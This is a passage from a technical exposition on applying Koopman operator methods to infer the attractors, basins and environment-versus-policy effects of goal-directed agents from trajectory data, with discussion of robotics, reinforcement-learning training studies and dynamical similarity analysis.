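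They prove these results for fixed, deterministic maps whose full state the observer can measure. They do not discuss learning agents, so applying the results to one is an inference. The agent's map changes as it learns, so the conditions hold at best while its policy is frozen or barely changing. If the policy chooses actions at random, the theorems do not directly apply.

A frozen, goal-seeking agent will usually not be measure-preserving. The agent on the line halves the length of any interval of starting states, and any agent that draws a wide basin into a small target region has to compress volume in a similar way. The convergence that the attractor account treats as the mark of a goal therefore removes the strongest guarantee. An agent that has settled into a repeating patrol can be measure-preserving, but data from the patrol alone contain no information about the basin. An observer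 would have to estimate the alternative bound from the same data, as Colbrook and colleagues do for their systems with friction.

Known smoothness is more plausible, at least for some agents. If a robot has limited speed and its controller responds gradually to its sensors, two nearby states stay close after one short step, and an engineer may be able to bound the distance between them. But many trained policies pick the action with the highest score. Where two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change of state can switch the choice from left to right, so the map is discontinuous and has no modulus of continuity. Collisions can also make the map discontinuous. Samples alone cannot establish whether the map is continuous, because a jump may lie between any two of them.

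If the bound is available, a single-limit method can take any chosen tolerance and find the values of $\lambda$ for which some observable has a residual below it, even when the agent compresses volume. The method can also certify each value it returns. These values describe the agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps, though they are not necessarily close to true eigenvalues.

The guarantees are strongest for agents in small, finite worlds, such as the grid agents whose moves we could all list in a table. The Koopman operator is then a finite matrix. If the policy is frozen and always takes its highest-rated action, an observer who has seen one step from every cell knows the matrix exactly and can compute all its eigenvalues.

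## Finding attractors and basins of attraction

If the observer has seen every move a grid agent makes, the eigenvalues of the Koopman matrix show how the agent's paths can end. A loop of $n$ cells contributes all the $n$th roots of 1, as the three-room patrol did. A cell where the agent stays put counts as a loop of length one, and every cell outside the loops contributes a 0. Suppose an agent either stops at the goal cell or circles forever through four other cells, depending on where it starts. The goal cell contributes a 1, and the loop contributes 1, $i$, −1 and $-i$. The eigenvalue 1 appears twice because the agent has two attractors.

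Agents with continuous states show similar patterns:

| Long-run behaviour | Spectrum | Eigenfunctions |
|---|---|---|
| one resting point | 1, and eigenvalues inside the unit circle | the decaying ones are zero at the point |
| one cycle | eigenvalues on the unit circle at multiples of one angle, and others inside it | the first kind track progress around the cycle; the decaying ones are zero all along it |
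| several attractors | 1, repeated once per attractor | constant on each basin |
| chaos | a continuous part | none for the continuous part |

Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023) give an example of a cycle that we can solve exactly in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*. A point moves around the origin at one radian per second while drifting towards the circle of radius 1. The cosine and sine of its angle rotate forever, which gives a pair of eigenvalues on the unit circle. If $r$ is the distance from the origin, the observable $1/r^2-1$ is zero on the circle and shrinks to about 14% of its value each second. Only this decay shows that the cycle attracts. Mauroy and Mezić (2014) point out in *Global stability analysis using the eigenfunctions of the Koopman operator* that eigenvalues on the unit circle describe motion along an attractor but not its stability.

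If an eigenfunction $g$ has eigenvalue 1, its value never changes along a trajectory, so $g(x)=g(F(x))=g(F(F(x)))$ and so on. When the trajectory approaches a resting point $x^*$ and $g$ is continuous there, $g(x)$ must equal $g(x^*)$. Hence $g$ is constant on the whole basin of $x^*$. *Data-driven Koopman mode approximation* (Berger and Jungers, 2026) uses this result to map basins. The eigenvalue 1 repeats because $g$ can take a different constant value on each basin, which gives one independent eigenfunction per attractor. However, the number of these eigenfunctions may not equal the number of attractors, because any conserved quantity also has eigenvalue 1. For example, a frictionless oscillator conserves energy but has no attractors.

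A continuous part of the spectrum does not prove chaos either. The twisted map of the disc has one, although its motion is orderly. Mauroy and Mezić give another example, $\dot x=-x^3$, for which the operator also has a continuous spectrum. Every trajectory converges to the resting point, but more slowly than exponentially.

### Proving that every start leads to the attractor

A *Lyapunov function* is zero at a resting point, positive elsewhere, and falls along every trajectory. Engineers use these functions to prove that a system settles, without having to compute its trajectories. Finding one can be difficult, but we can get them directly from eigenfunctions. For the agent with one target at 3, the eigenfunction $x-3$ halves in size at every step, so $|x-3|$ is a Lyapunov function.

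Mauroy and Mezić prove a general version for a closed, bounded region that no trajectory leaves. If an eigenfunction $\varphi$ is continuous on the region and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is inside the unit circle, every trajectory in the region approaches the set of states where $\varphi=0$. This follows by continuity, because after $t$ steps $|\varphi|$ along a trajectory is $|\lambda|^t$ times its starting value, which tends to zero.

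The set where a single eigenfunction is zero may be larger than the attractor. Suppose an agent on a plane halves its east–west distance from a target at each step and reduces its north–south distance by a tenth. The eigenfunction for the first motion is zero along a north–south line, and the eigenfunction for the second is zero along an east–west line. Only the target lies on both. The sum of the two eigenfunctions' absolute values is a Lyapunov function that falls by at least a tenth at every step. Identifying a resting point in $N$ dimensions typically takes $N$ eigenfunctions, and identifying a cycle takes $N-1$.

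The converse also holds for a resting point whose local rates of approach are all distinct and nonzero. If the point attracts the whole region, then $N$ smooth, decaying eigenfunctions exist throughout the region. Any ordinary attractor has such eigenfunctions near its resting point, so they show that the point attracts the whole region only if they exist throughout it. A fit to a few trajectories does not establish this, even if the residuals on those trajectories are small.

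In *Learn Locally, Extend Globally*, Netto, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a basin fitted eigenfunctions can certify, using a simulated generator connected to a large power grid. After a fault, the generator either returns to normal operation or falls out of step with the grid. They applied extended DMD to 45 runs of 0.8 seconds, all starting near the resting point, and built Lyapunov functions from the eigenfunctions. They then used the generator's equations to check, at each point on a fine grid of states, that the functions decrease along trajectories. With polynomials up to degree six, the best function certified 66% of the basin, compared with 8% for the standard linear approximation around the resting point.

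The check against the equations was necessary. With polynomials up to degree two, the fitted decay rate was −1.005, close to the true value of −1, but the eigenfunction could not be used to certify any of the basin. Small errors in its coefficients made it negative at some states near the resting point. A correct eigenvalue is therefore weak evidence that its eigenfunction is accurate.

Netto and colleagues also recovered the whole basin, to the resolution of the grid, by simulating the equations from 122,301 starting points and recording which trajectories entered a small certified region around the resting point. They acknowledge that any certified region would have worked, including one from the linear approximation, so the basin was found mostly by simulation. An observer with only recorded trajectories could neither certify a region nor run the simulations.

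### An agent with two targets

Now give the agent on the line two targets, at −1 and 1, and let it move by the rule

$$F(x)=\frac{2x}{\sqrt{1+3x^2}}.$$

From 0.1 it visits 0.20, 0.37, 0.63, 0.85 and 0.95, and from −0.1 it visits the mirror images of these positions. At exactly 0 it stays put, but the slightest push sends it towards one target or the other, so 0 is the boundary between the basins. (This is the system $\dot x=x-x^3$, another of Liu and colleagues' examples, sampled at regular intervals.)

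One eigenfunction, $s(x)$, equals 1 to the right of the boundary and −1 to the left. It has eigenvalue 1 and shows which basin a state is in, and therefore which target it will reach. Another, $\varphi(x)=1/x^2-1$, has eigenvalue 0.25, so for a trajectory starting at $x=0.1$ its value falls from 99 to 24.75 in one step. It grows without limit towards the boundary and is zero at both targets, so the targets can be found by locating its zeros.

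As before, a zero marks a target only if the eigenvalue is inside the unit circle. *On the algebra of Koopman eigenfunctions and on some of their infinities* (2026) notes that real powers of eigenfunctions, including negative ones, are also eigenfunctions. The reciprocal $1/\varphi=x^2/(1-x^2)$ has eigenvalue 4 and is zero at the boundary and infinite at the targets.

In practice the jump in $s$ is hard to fit. Polynomials are smooth, so they approximate a jump badly unless their degree is very high. Berger and Jungers avoid a fixed dictionary by applying the operator repeatedly to a neural network. The two-target line shows why this works. If we start with the observable $x$, its forecast five steps ahead is 0.95 from a start at 0.1 and −0.95 from −0.1, and the forecast gets closer to $s$ with each further step. At each round, Berger and Jungers train a network so that its value at each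 state matches the previous network's value at the next state. The training data are single steps, so the method can work out where a start leads even if no recorded run is long enough to arrive there.

Berger and Jungers tested the method on the Duffing oscillator with friction, in which a particle settles in one of two valleys, using 10,000 single steps from random starts. The flat parts of the two learned eigenfunctions reproduced the interleaved basins in broad outline, with relative errors of 0.10 and 0.06. Extended DMD with polynomials of degree three or six got the constant eigenfunction right but had an error of 0.58 on the other, and higher degrees increased that error. The comparison shows that polynomials suit this problem badly, but other dictionaries might do better. Berger and Jungers say that their map of the basins is an illustration and does not certify anything.

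When noise occasionally moves an agent from one basin to the other, the second eigenvalue drops slightly below 1, and the basins become long-lived regimes instead of permanent destinations. The second eigenfunction can still show where the boundary between the noise-free basins was. In *Data-driven analysis of metastability in a stochastic bistable system* (2026), the line where this eigenfunction is zero closely matched that boundary for several strengths of noise and of a rotation added to the motion. The analysis used only data, not the equations. Noise may help the observer, because a single long run can then visit both basins.

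### Can one linear model represent several targets?

The jump in $s$ is related to a dispute in the Koopman literature about whether a system with several isolated resting points can have a one-to-one *finite linear model*. Such a model assigns each state $x$ a list of numbers $z=G(x)$ that evolves by a fixed matrix, $z(t+1)=Az(t)$. If $G$ is one-to-one, different states get different lists, and the model preserves everything about the original system.

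The doubt arises because a linear system cannot have exactly two resting points. If two lists are at rest, so is every list on the line through them. According to Liu and colleagues, Brunton and colleagues claimed in 2016 that no one-to-one model was possible. In 2019 Bakker and colleagues found one for a one-dimensional system with three resting points, but their $G$ was discontinuous. They conjectured that the discontinuities must lie on basin boundaries.

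Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023) disproved the general claim with smooth examples in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*. They start with a linear system in three dimensions, in which points move along hyperbolas at constant height. On each horizontal plane, the centre is a resting point that trajectories approach from one pair of directions and leave along another. They take two of these planes, cut a quadrant out of each, and join what remains with a curved sheet made of whole trajectories. The result is a single smooth surface, equivalent to an ordinary plane, with exactly two resting points. The motion on it is linear because it is part of a linear system.

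They extend this to any finite number of resting points in any dimension above one, and show that the list can include the state itself. The number of variables can be large. Their example with two resting points on a plane uses a 20-dimensional linear model.

Liu and colleagues give conditions under which the old claim is true. They use the term *limit set* for the set of states that a trajectory keeps returning close to as time goes on. It may be a resting point, a cycle or a chaotic attractor, and an unstable resting point also counts, because a trajectory can start there and stay. Their theorem assumes that

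- $G$ is continuous, and the region of states is connected by paths;
- every trajectory stays within some closed, bounded part of the region;
- the region contains more than one limit set, but at most countably many.

Every such $G$ then sends all the limit sets to the same place in the linear model, so it cannot be one-to-one.

We can see why on the two-target line. The starts 0.001 and −0.001 are close together, so a continuous $G$ gives them almost identical lists. The difference between two solutions of a linear system is also a solution, and since all trajectories here are bounded, this difference can grow by at most a fixed factor. The two starts lead to 1 and −1, so $G(1)$ and $G(-1)$ must be almost equal. The same argument holds for starts arbitrarily close to 0, so $G(1)$ and $G(-1)$ must be exactly equal.

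The counterexamples are consistent with the theorem because most of their trajectories run off to infinity and their resting points attract almost nothing, so none of these points is an attractor. Arathoon and Kvalheim add that having several attracting resting points is itself an obstruction. Their examples are therefore of little help in studying an agent with several targets that each attract the states around them. No continuous finite linear model can distinguish between such an agent's targets.

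The obstruction also affects models learned from data. Liu and colleagues prove that if a continuous $G$ separates two limit sets, it cannot fit the data perfectly once the sampling is fine enough and the samples cover the region densely enough. An analyst who trains a network to zero error could therefore obtain a $G$ that separates none of the agent's targets from each other. The theorem still allows approximate fits. Berger and Jungers' continuous networks separate the valleys by changing steeply near the boundary, with some error there.

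Another way around the problem is to fit a separate model in each basin, as earlier authors recommended. If we remove the point 0 from the two-target line, the eigenfunction $1/x^2-1$ is continuous on each of the remaining pieces. But this requires knowing the basins in advance. We can avoid that requirement by counting transitions between cells, because this method uses functions that are 1 in one cell and 0 elsewhere, which already have jumps. With small enough cells around the two targets, the table of transitions has the eigenvalue 1 twice. A cell that straddles the boundary between the basins gets an intermediate value in the eigenfunction, so the method locates the boundary to within one cell.

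### Evidence from robots

The most practical experience with these models comes from robotics. *KoopMotion* (Li, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from demonstrations how to move to a goal, which makes it the closest robotic test of whether attractors can be recovered from trajectories. The data were 30 handwriting motions, each drawn seven times from different starting points to the same end point. The system learned from positions alone, using every fortieth sample, which is less than 3% of the data.

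The model's observables are the position and a set of cosines whose frequencies it learns. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| prediction | errors in the observables one step ahead | 1 |
| divergence | spreading or narrowing of the flow at the demonstrated positions | 0.01 |
| goal | any change in the observables at the end point after one step | 0.01 |

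For each motion, Li and colleagues then released the model from 500 random positions in a square around the demonstrations. Every path either reached the end point or hit the edge of the square, and the paths that hit the edge reached the end point when the square was enlarged. For three of the motions, they report that all eigenvalues of the learned matrix are inside the unit circle. A miniature boat followed these three flows to their goals in a tank of moving water.

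However, the model was given the goal and did not have to learn it. The third loss takes the end point as an input and makes it a resting point, but does not require it to attract nearby states. That attraction has to come from the demonstrations and the other losses. Li and colleagues illustrate this by removing losses. With the prediction loss alone, the flow nearly converged to the goal. Adding the goal loss created an unwanted attractor elsewhere, and only all three losses together gave the desired flow. The prediction-only result is the best evidence here that demonstrations contain enough information to locate an attractor, but it is one example and the flow did not fully converge.

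The basin found from the 500 starts also describes the fitted model rather than the person who drew the motions, because nobody knows where that person's hand would have gone from those positions. The experiment could not have revealed a second target either. All demonstrations of a motion share an end point, and a linear model with every eigenvalue inside the unit circle has only one resting point when run forward in its own observables.

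Most other robotic work uses Koopman models for control. *Koopman Operators in Robot Learning* (Shi, Haseli and colleagues, 2024) reviews applications to drones, legged robots, robot arms, soft robots and teams of robots. Typically, engineers fit a linear model of how the robot responds to commands, choose an objective function, such as distance from a desired path plus effort, and compute the commands that minimise it. Good performance shows that the model, often fitted to little data, predicts the robot's responses well enough for control. It is not evidence that the method can recover an objective function from behaviour, because the engineers supplied the function.

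A model's success in control is also fairly weak evidence that it predicts attractors correctly. In *model predictive control*, one of the main designs in the tutorial by Mezić and colleagues, the controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first command, measures the new state and plans again. Each measurement corrects the model's errors before they accumulate. An observer who wants to know where an agent will end up has to run the model forward without these corrections. The forecast alone does not show whether the place where the agent ends up is a goal.

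### Basins that no trajectory entered

All of these methods depend on where the trajectories have been. For example, a second agent could follow the same rule as the two-target agent to the right of 0 but, to the left of 0, double its position at every step and so move away from 0 forever. Trajectories that start to the right of 0 are the same for both agents, and so are the matrices, eigenvalues and residuals computed from them. If the analyst's dictionary contains $1/x^2$, the fitted eigenfunction is zero at −1 for both agents, although −1 is a target only for the first.

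Random starts partly solve this problem. Liu and colleagues note that drawing starts from a distribution that gives every part of the region some probability will eventually cover it densely. A finite number of starts can still miss a basin. If a basin occupies a fraction $p$ of the region, $n$ independent, uniformly drawn starts all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. With 500 starts, as in the KoopMotion test, the chance of missing a basin is under 1% if it fills 1% of the region, but about 61% if it fills 0.1%.

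Mapping the basins in detail requires trajectories from many more starting points. Budišić and colleagues point out that simulations may need a mesh over the entire state space even when the attractor has few dimensions, because the analyst does not know where it lies. Broad coverage also requires a dictionary that can represent the dynamics over a larger region. When Netto and colleagues replaced their short local runs with 200 longer ones spread over a much wider area, they certified no more than 0.1% of the basin with any dictionary. The large swings dominated the fit, and none of the dictionaries could represent them.

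An observer who has only the logs of a deployed agent cannot choose the starting states. The agent's policy and its usual surroundings determine which states appear, so the logs may contain thousands of runs from a single basin. To find another basin, someone has to place the agent, or an accurate simulation of it, in states that it does not normally reach.

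## Separating the agent from its environment

Every eigenvalue so far has described an agent and its environment together. When the agent on the line closed a fraction $k$ of its distance from the target, the eigenvalue was $1-k$. The $k$ came from the policy and the 1 from the environment, which leaves the agent in place when it does not act. Another agent might be on a slope that by itself multiplies the distance by 1.5 at each step. If this agent pushes back by the full distance, its eigenvalue is $1.5-1=0.5$. The original agent, which closed half the distance on flat ground, has the same eigenvalue. We cannot tell the two apart from their positions alone, although the agent on the slope pushes twice as hard at any given distance.

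An observer who also records the actions can try to separate the agent's contribution from the environment's. *Generalizing Koopman Theory to allow for inputs and control* (Proctor, Brunton and Kutz, 2016) extends the Koopman operator to observables that depend on both the state and the action. The analyst then has to decide how the action evolves from one step to the next. If a policy determines the action from the state, the action can be included in the state, and the operator describes the closed loop as before. If the analyst treats actions as external inputs with no dynamics of their own, the operator describes how the environment responds to them.

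### Fitting two matrices

*DMD with control* (DMDc) takes the second view. It fits the model

$$x(t+1)=Ax(t)+Bu(t),$$

in which $A$ describes what the state does without any action and $B$ describes what the action adds. If the policy is linear, $u=Kx$, substituting it gives $x(t+1)=(A+BK)x(t)$. Ordinary DMD can only find the sum $A+BK$.

If we already know $B$, we can subtract $Bu(t)$ from each next state and apply ordinary DMD to what remains. When $B$ is unknown, we stack each state and action into one vector and fit both matrices at once by least squares. When the data have many variables, we also compress the stacked data and the next states separately, keeping only the strongest patterns in each. The next states need their own compression because the patterns in the stacked data mix states with actions, so they cannot serve as coordinates for the state alone.

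*Dynamic mode decomposition with control* (Proctor, Brunton and Kutz, 2014) illustrates its method, DMDc, with two variables. Without control, the first grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step and the second shrinks to a tenth of its value. The action affects only the first variable, and a controller sets the action to minus that variable's value. The first variable therefore halves at each step, going from 4 to 2, 1 and 0.5. Ordinary DMD would find the eigenvalue 0.5 and suggest that the environment is stable, while DMDc recovers the true value of 1.5.

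It does so only because Proctor and colleagues supply the true $B$ in this example. Without it, the first variable and the action carry the same information, and any coefficients $a$ and $b$ with $a-b=0.5$ fit the data perfectly. The usual software picks the solution with the smallest entries, $a=0.25$ and $b=-0.25$. In that model, the environment is strongly stable and the actions push in the wrong direction.

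DMDc does much better when the actions vary freely. In another example, Proctor and colleagues drove simulated five-dimensional systems with random inputs and recorded 100 measurements. DMDc found both matrices from these data, and the fitted model's response was indistinguishable from the true response.

### What pure feedback hides

Place the target at 0, so that we can ignore constants, and let the agent choose $u=-0.618x$. On flat ground, where the environment simply adds the action to the position, the next position is $0.382x$. At least three quite different environments fit this record:

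| $A$ | $B$ | Without any action | Effect of an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | the agent stays where it is | moves it by the intended amount |
| 0.382 | 0 | the agent drifts towards the target | none |
| 1.618 | 2 | the agent drifts away from the target | moves it twice as far |

The three pairs all predict $0.382x$, and so does any other pair with $A=0.382+0.618B$. More data from the same policy cannot distinguish these pairs, because every new observation satisfies the same equation. The residual check cannot either, since they all have zero error.

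These differences matter for identifying goals. In the second environment, the agent's actions have no effect, and it drifts to the target like the bead in syrup. In the third, it reaches the target only by overcoming a force that pushes it away. If the agent started at 1 and took no action, the three models would predict next positions of 1, 0.382 and 1.618, respectively. A single step with zero action away from the target would therefore distinguish them, but the policy takes that action only at the target, where all three predictions agree.

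The record still determines the closed-loop eigenvalue, 0.382, and, since it includes actions, the policy's gain, −0.618. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) shows how such partial knowledge can be useful, with an example of an unstable two-variable system observed at only three successive times. These data are not enough to identify $A$ and $B$, yet they determine a single feedback gain that stabilises every system consistent with them. Similarly, on the line, the agent's own gain gives an eigenvalue of 0.382 in every environment consistent with the record, but any other gain would make the motion unstable if $B$ were large enough. So the observer can know that this policy works here without knowing why, or whether a slightly different one would.

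A nonlinear policy creates the same ambiguity. If $u=\pi(x)$ throughout the record, then $u-\pi(x)$ is always zero, and we can add any multiple of it to a model of the environment without changing the fit. This ambiguity may not show up in DMDc. Suppose the policy always pushes at full strength, either left or right. No linear combination of position and velocity reproduces this switching, so the least-squares problem may have a unique solution. That solution is correct only if the environment is linear in the chosen observables. The ambiguity returns if the dictionary is rich enough to represent the switching.

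Disturbances can also hide the effect of an agent's actions. Suppose an agent cancels each gust of wind with an equal push the other way. The agent never moves, so a model fitted to predict its movement from its actions estimates that they have no effect, even though they are all that keep it in place. Dahdah and Forbes (2023) describe the general problem in *Closed-loop Koopman operator approximation*. Feedback makes a system's input depend on its output, so treating the recorded input as external can bias the estimates. They add that the bias is sometimes small enough to ignore.

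### Getting independent variation in the actions

With $n$ state variables and $m$ action variables, the stacked record has to vary in $n+m$ independent directions to determine both matrices. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) contrasts this with the case where $B$ is known, which only requires the states to vary in $n$ independent directions. On the line, determining both matrices requires variation in two directions, but the record under the fixed policy varies in only one.

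The simplest remedy is to add some randomness to the actions. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already do this during training, sampling each action from a probability distribution to explore. A deployed agent may always take its highest-rated action, which removes the variation that the observer needs.

A change of policy can also help. Lecture slides by Pelckmans (2010) show that two different feedback gains are enough to determine $a$ and $b$ in a system with one state and one action. If the agent on the line sometimes uses a gain of 0.5 instead of 0.618, we get two equations, $a-0.618b=0.382$ and $a-0.5b=0.5$, whose only solution is $a=b=1$. An observer with recordings from several stages of an agent's training could use the same method, assuming the environment stayed fixed while the policy changed. The closer the two gains are, the more noise affects the estimates of $a$ and $b$.

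Even a single fixed policy is sometimes enough. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying systems with one input and one output under fixed, noise-free linear feedback and no outside signal. For example, the agent on the line might react one step late, moving by minus half its *previous* position. Starting with two readings of 8, it goes to 4 and then 0. The last two steps give $8a-4b=4$ and $4a-4b=0$, so again $a=b=1$. This works because the action is no longer a function of the present position, but it also requires knowing that the environment has no such delay.

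In *Identification of processes in closed loop*, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström likewise found that fitting a model directly to the recorded inputs and outputs gives correct estimates in several cases with feedback, and that feedback does not necessarily make the estimates less accurate. Data recorded under feedback therefore need not be discarded, but how the actions vary should be checked.

For systems that engineers cannot safely run without a controller, Dahdah and Forbes record the external command that the controller is meant to follow. They then fit models of the closed loop and the controlled system together, using the controller's known equations to separate them. They demonstrated this on a simulated oscillator and a real inverted pendulum on a rotating arm. The method suits an engineer who built the controller. A trained agent's controller is its policy, so an observer would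 need to know the policy already, which behavioural methods are meant to avoid. Overriding a few of the agent's actions at random and recording the results requires less knowledge, but it requires permission to interfere.

### Eigenvalues of agents in training

Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, applied DMDc to agents trained by reinforcement learning. The study used three standard simulated tasks:

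- In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and earns a point for each step that the pole stays up.
- In Acrobot, the agent applies torque to the joint between two hanging links to swing the free end above a line, and loses a point for each step that this takes.
- In LunarLander, the agent fires engines to land a craft between two flags. The reward combines terms for landing, crashing, speed and engine use.

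Redman used two common algorithms, PPO and A2C, and trained 25 agents from independent starts for each combination of task and algorithm. At regular checkpoints during training, Redman sampled 100 fresh trials from each agent, recorded the states and actions, and fitted a separate $A$ and $B$. The observables were the state variables and several delayed copies of them. Each possible action had its own input, equal to 1 when the agent took that action and 0 otherwise.

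| Setting | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Possible actions | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Training epochs | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Epochs between checkpoints | 200 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Longest trial (steps) | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Delays | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compression setting | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The compression setting determines how much of the data the fit keeps. At 0.95, the fit keeps just enough of the strongest patterns to account for 95% of the total strength.

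Redman followed two measures. One was the size of the largest eigenvalue of $A$, which shows whether the slowest-fading part of the fitted motion grows, persists or dies away. The other measured *controllability*, the ability of some sequence of actions to bring the system to any chosen state in finite time. For a linear model with $n$ state variables, this depends on the matrix

$$[\,B,\;AB,\;A^2B,\;\dots,\;A^{n-1}B\,].$$

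The first block contains the directions in which an action moves the state immediately, the second contains those in which its effect continues one step later, and so on. If the blocks together span all $n$ directions, the model is controllable. Redman divided the number of spanned directions by the maximum, so a score of 1 means full controllability. In the two-variable example by Proctor and colleagues, actions never reach the second variable, so the score is 0.5.

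On CartPole, agents trained with PPO did better than those trained with A2C after the first 200 epochs. Their largest eigenvalue was also closer to 1, which Redman interprets as greater stability. The two groups had similar controllability scores, which rose with training.

The A2C agents' reward barely changed during the 1,000 epochs, but towards the end their largest eigenvalue shrank and their controllability score rose. Redman took this as a sign that they were improving in a way the reward did not yet show, and trained A2C agents for another 1,000 epochs to check. The reward began to rise after epoch 1,000 and was much higher by epoch 1,600. Redman proposes that the two measures could act as hidden progress measures, which reveal learning before performance improves.

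Extending the training was a real test of the prediction, which came true. But this is one success, for one algorithm on the easiest task, and it concerns averages over 25 agents. The evidence would be stronger if the individual agents whose measures changed first were also the first to improve. Redman does not report that comparison, nor whether a simpler measure, such as how far the pole typically leans, would also have predicted the improvement.

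On Acrobot, the A2C agents improved quickly at first, reaching a reward of about −300 within 2,000 epochs, and their largest eigenvalue fell rapidly over the same period. The PPO agents improved more slowly at first but ended with a better reward, a larger fall in the eigenvalue and a larger rise in controllability. Redman describes the better agents as less stable, because the task calls for a brief burst of motion to carry the free end over the line. The trial ends when the free end crosses the line, so the goal is not an attractor and a search for resting points would miss it.

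The LunarLander results were more like those from CartPole. PPO agents earned more reward than A2C agents after the first 10,000 epochs, and their largest eigenvalue was smaller and their controllability score higher. The A2C agents improved on both measures early in training and then stopped improving.

The largest eigenvalue thus fell as performance improved in all three tasks, but Redman interprets the fall as growing stability in two tasks and growing transience in the third. No single value is best for all three, so a smaller eigenvalue is not a general sign of competence. A balancing agent needs motion that persists near the upright position, while a swinging agent has to leave its starting position. An observer who did not know the task could not tell which interpretation applied.

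Controllability is no better as a general sign of goal-directed behaviour. After 6,000 epochs on Acrobot, PPO and A2C agents earned similar rewards but had very different controllability scores. Neither measure identifies what an agent is trying to do.

### Why does the environment's matrix change?

In an exact model, $A$ describes only the environment. Training changes the policy, but it does not change gravity, the length of the pole or the power of the engines. The true $A$ and $B$ should therefore be the same at every checkpoint, as should the largest eigenvalue and the controllability score. The changes that Redman found show that the fits did not isolate the environment.

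In CartPole, some of the policy's stabilising effect has probably ended up in $A$. With the simulator's standard settings, an uncorrected pole near upright tilts about 8% further from vertical at each step, so the environment has an eigenvalue of about 1.08. An expert agent counteracts this instability but does not remove it from the environment, so a fit that separated agent from environment would return 1.08 however good the agent was. Instead, the largest eigenvalue was nearer to 1 for the better agents.

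The feedback problem is one way this can happen. As training makes an agent more certain of its choices, its actions vary less independently of the state, so it becomes harder to tell from the data which changes the actions caused and which were the natural motion of the environment. Redman checked that the fitted models reproduced the data with a mean-squared error below 0.01. This is a sensible check on prediction, but the three environments in the earlier table all had zero error even though their controllability scores differed (1, 0 and 1).

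The agent's choice of states also affects the fit. Consider the environment that adds $u$ to $x$, and suppose the dictionary includes $x^2$. Its next value is

$$(x+u)^2=x^2+2xu+u^2.$$

The term $2xu$ makes the effect of an action depend on the position, which a constant $B$ cannot express. If the agent stays near $x = 3$, the best fit gives an effect of about $6u$, and if it stays near $x = 1$, about $2u$. Training changes where the agent spends its time, so the fitted matrix changes even though the environment does not. This is likely to matter on Acrobot, where the effect of a torque depends on the angles of the links. It matters less on CartPole, because the trial ends once the pole leans too far, and the physics is nearly linear within the allowed range.

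The compression may also contribute. The fit's coordinates come from the strongest patterns in the data, which differ between a record of falling poles and a record of balanced ones. The fit may discard small corrective movements.

Redman's wording suggests a looser reading of $A$, as a description of the behaviour an agent displays in its environment. On this reading, the measures can still be useful for following training or comparing algorithms, but they characterise the closed loop of agent and environment, and "stability" and "controllability" lose their usual engineering meaning.

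Because these tasks run in a simulator, the explanations are easy to test. One could replace a fifth of the actions at every checkpoint with random ones and refit. If the eigenvalue then no longer changed between checkpoints, feedback would be the likely cause. If it still changed, one could start every agent from the same set of states and record only a few steps, so that all the fits describe the same region. Redman reports neither test.

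The study also depends on favourable conditions. The agents could observe the full state and had only a few possible actions, and the environments were deterministic and did not change over time. Redman acknowledges these limits and leaves harder environments to future work.

### Comparing agents through their activations

*Dynamical similarity analysis* (DSA), a method from 2023, compares the fitted matrices of two systems instead of interpreting the eigenvalues of one. Two systems may behave alike but use different coordinates, so DSA first looks for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings their matrices as close together as possible:

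$$d(A_1,A_2)=\min_Q\|QA_1Q^T-A_2\|.$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A distance of 0 means the matrices are identical after a rotation or reflection.

DSA ignores inputs, so two similar systems can look different just because their inputs differ. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow et al., 2026) addresses this by fitting both $A$ and $B$, using a variant of DMDc designed for systems with some unmeasured variables. It then looks for the rotation or reflection that best aligns the two systems' controllability matrices, and uses it to compare the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately.

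They applied the method to artificial flies that search for the source of an odour in a simulated, windy arena. Each agent senses the wind direction and the odour, but it detects the odour only intermittently because turbulence breaks it into patches. Each agent is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory in its hidden activations. Huang and colleagues trained 15 agents independently and compared the five best with the five worst. The best found the source in 20% to 65% of 200 test episodes, and the worst never found it.

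The matrices here have different meanings from those in Redman's study. The state is the network's hidden activations, and the input is what the agent senses. $A$ therefore describes how the network's memory evolves by itself, and $B$ describes how sensory input affects it. The method does not use the network's weights, but it needs recordings of its hidden activations, so the analysis could not be repeated from the flies' paths alone.

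The five best agents had similar $B$ matrices, clearly separate from those of the five worst, but the two groups' $A$ matrices did not differ significantly. Huang and colleagues conclude that success in this task depends heavily on fast responses to wind and odour. Sensations also affected more dimensions of the network's activity in the best agents. During training, the best agents converged on similar responses while the worst became more varied. Huang and colleagues compare this to the "Anna Karenina principle", which holds that successes resemble one another and failures differ.

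The comparison leaves out the five agents in the middle, so it does not show whether similarity rises steadily with performance. Some of the difference in $B$ may also come from what the agents sensed rather than how their networks work. An agent that loses the odour early senses little of it afterwards, which gives the fit less information about how its network would respond. Playing the same recorded sensations to all ten networks would remove this confounder.

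Feedback is present here too, because an agent's movements determine what it smells next. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that separating state from input can be intractable when the input is a linear function of the state. Turbulence probably helps in the odour task, since it varies the input in ways that the agent does not control. In a further experiment, on networks trained to reach for targets, the researchers replaced the true inputs with random numbers, and the distances between $A$ matrices still correlated strongly with the original ones. This suggests that the comparison of $A$ matrices depends little on the input. An analyst who does not know the true input may therefore still be able to make the comparison, but a plausible distance between $A$ matrices is weak evidence that state and input have been separated successfully.

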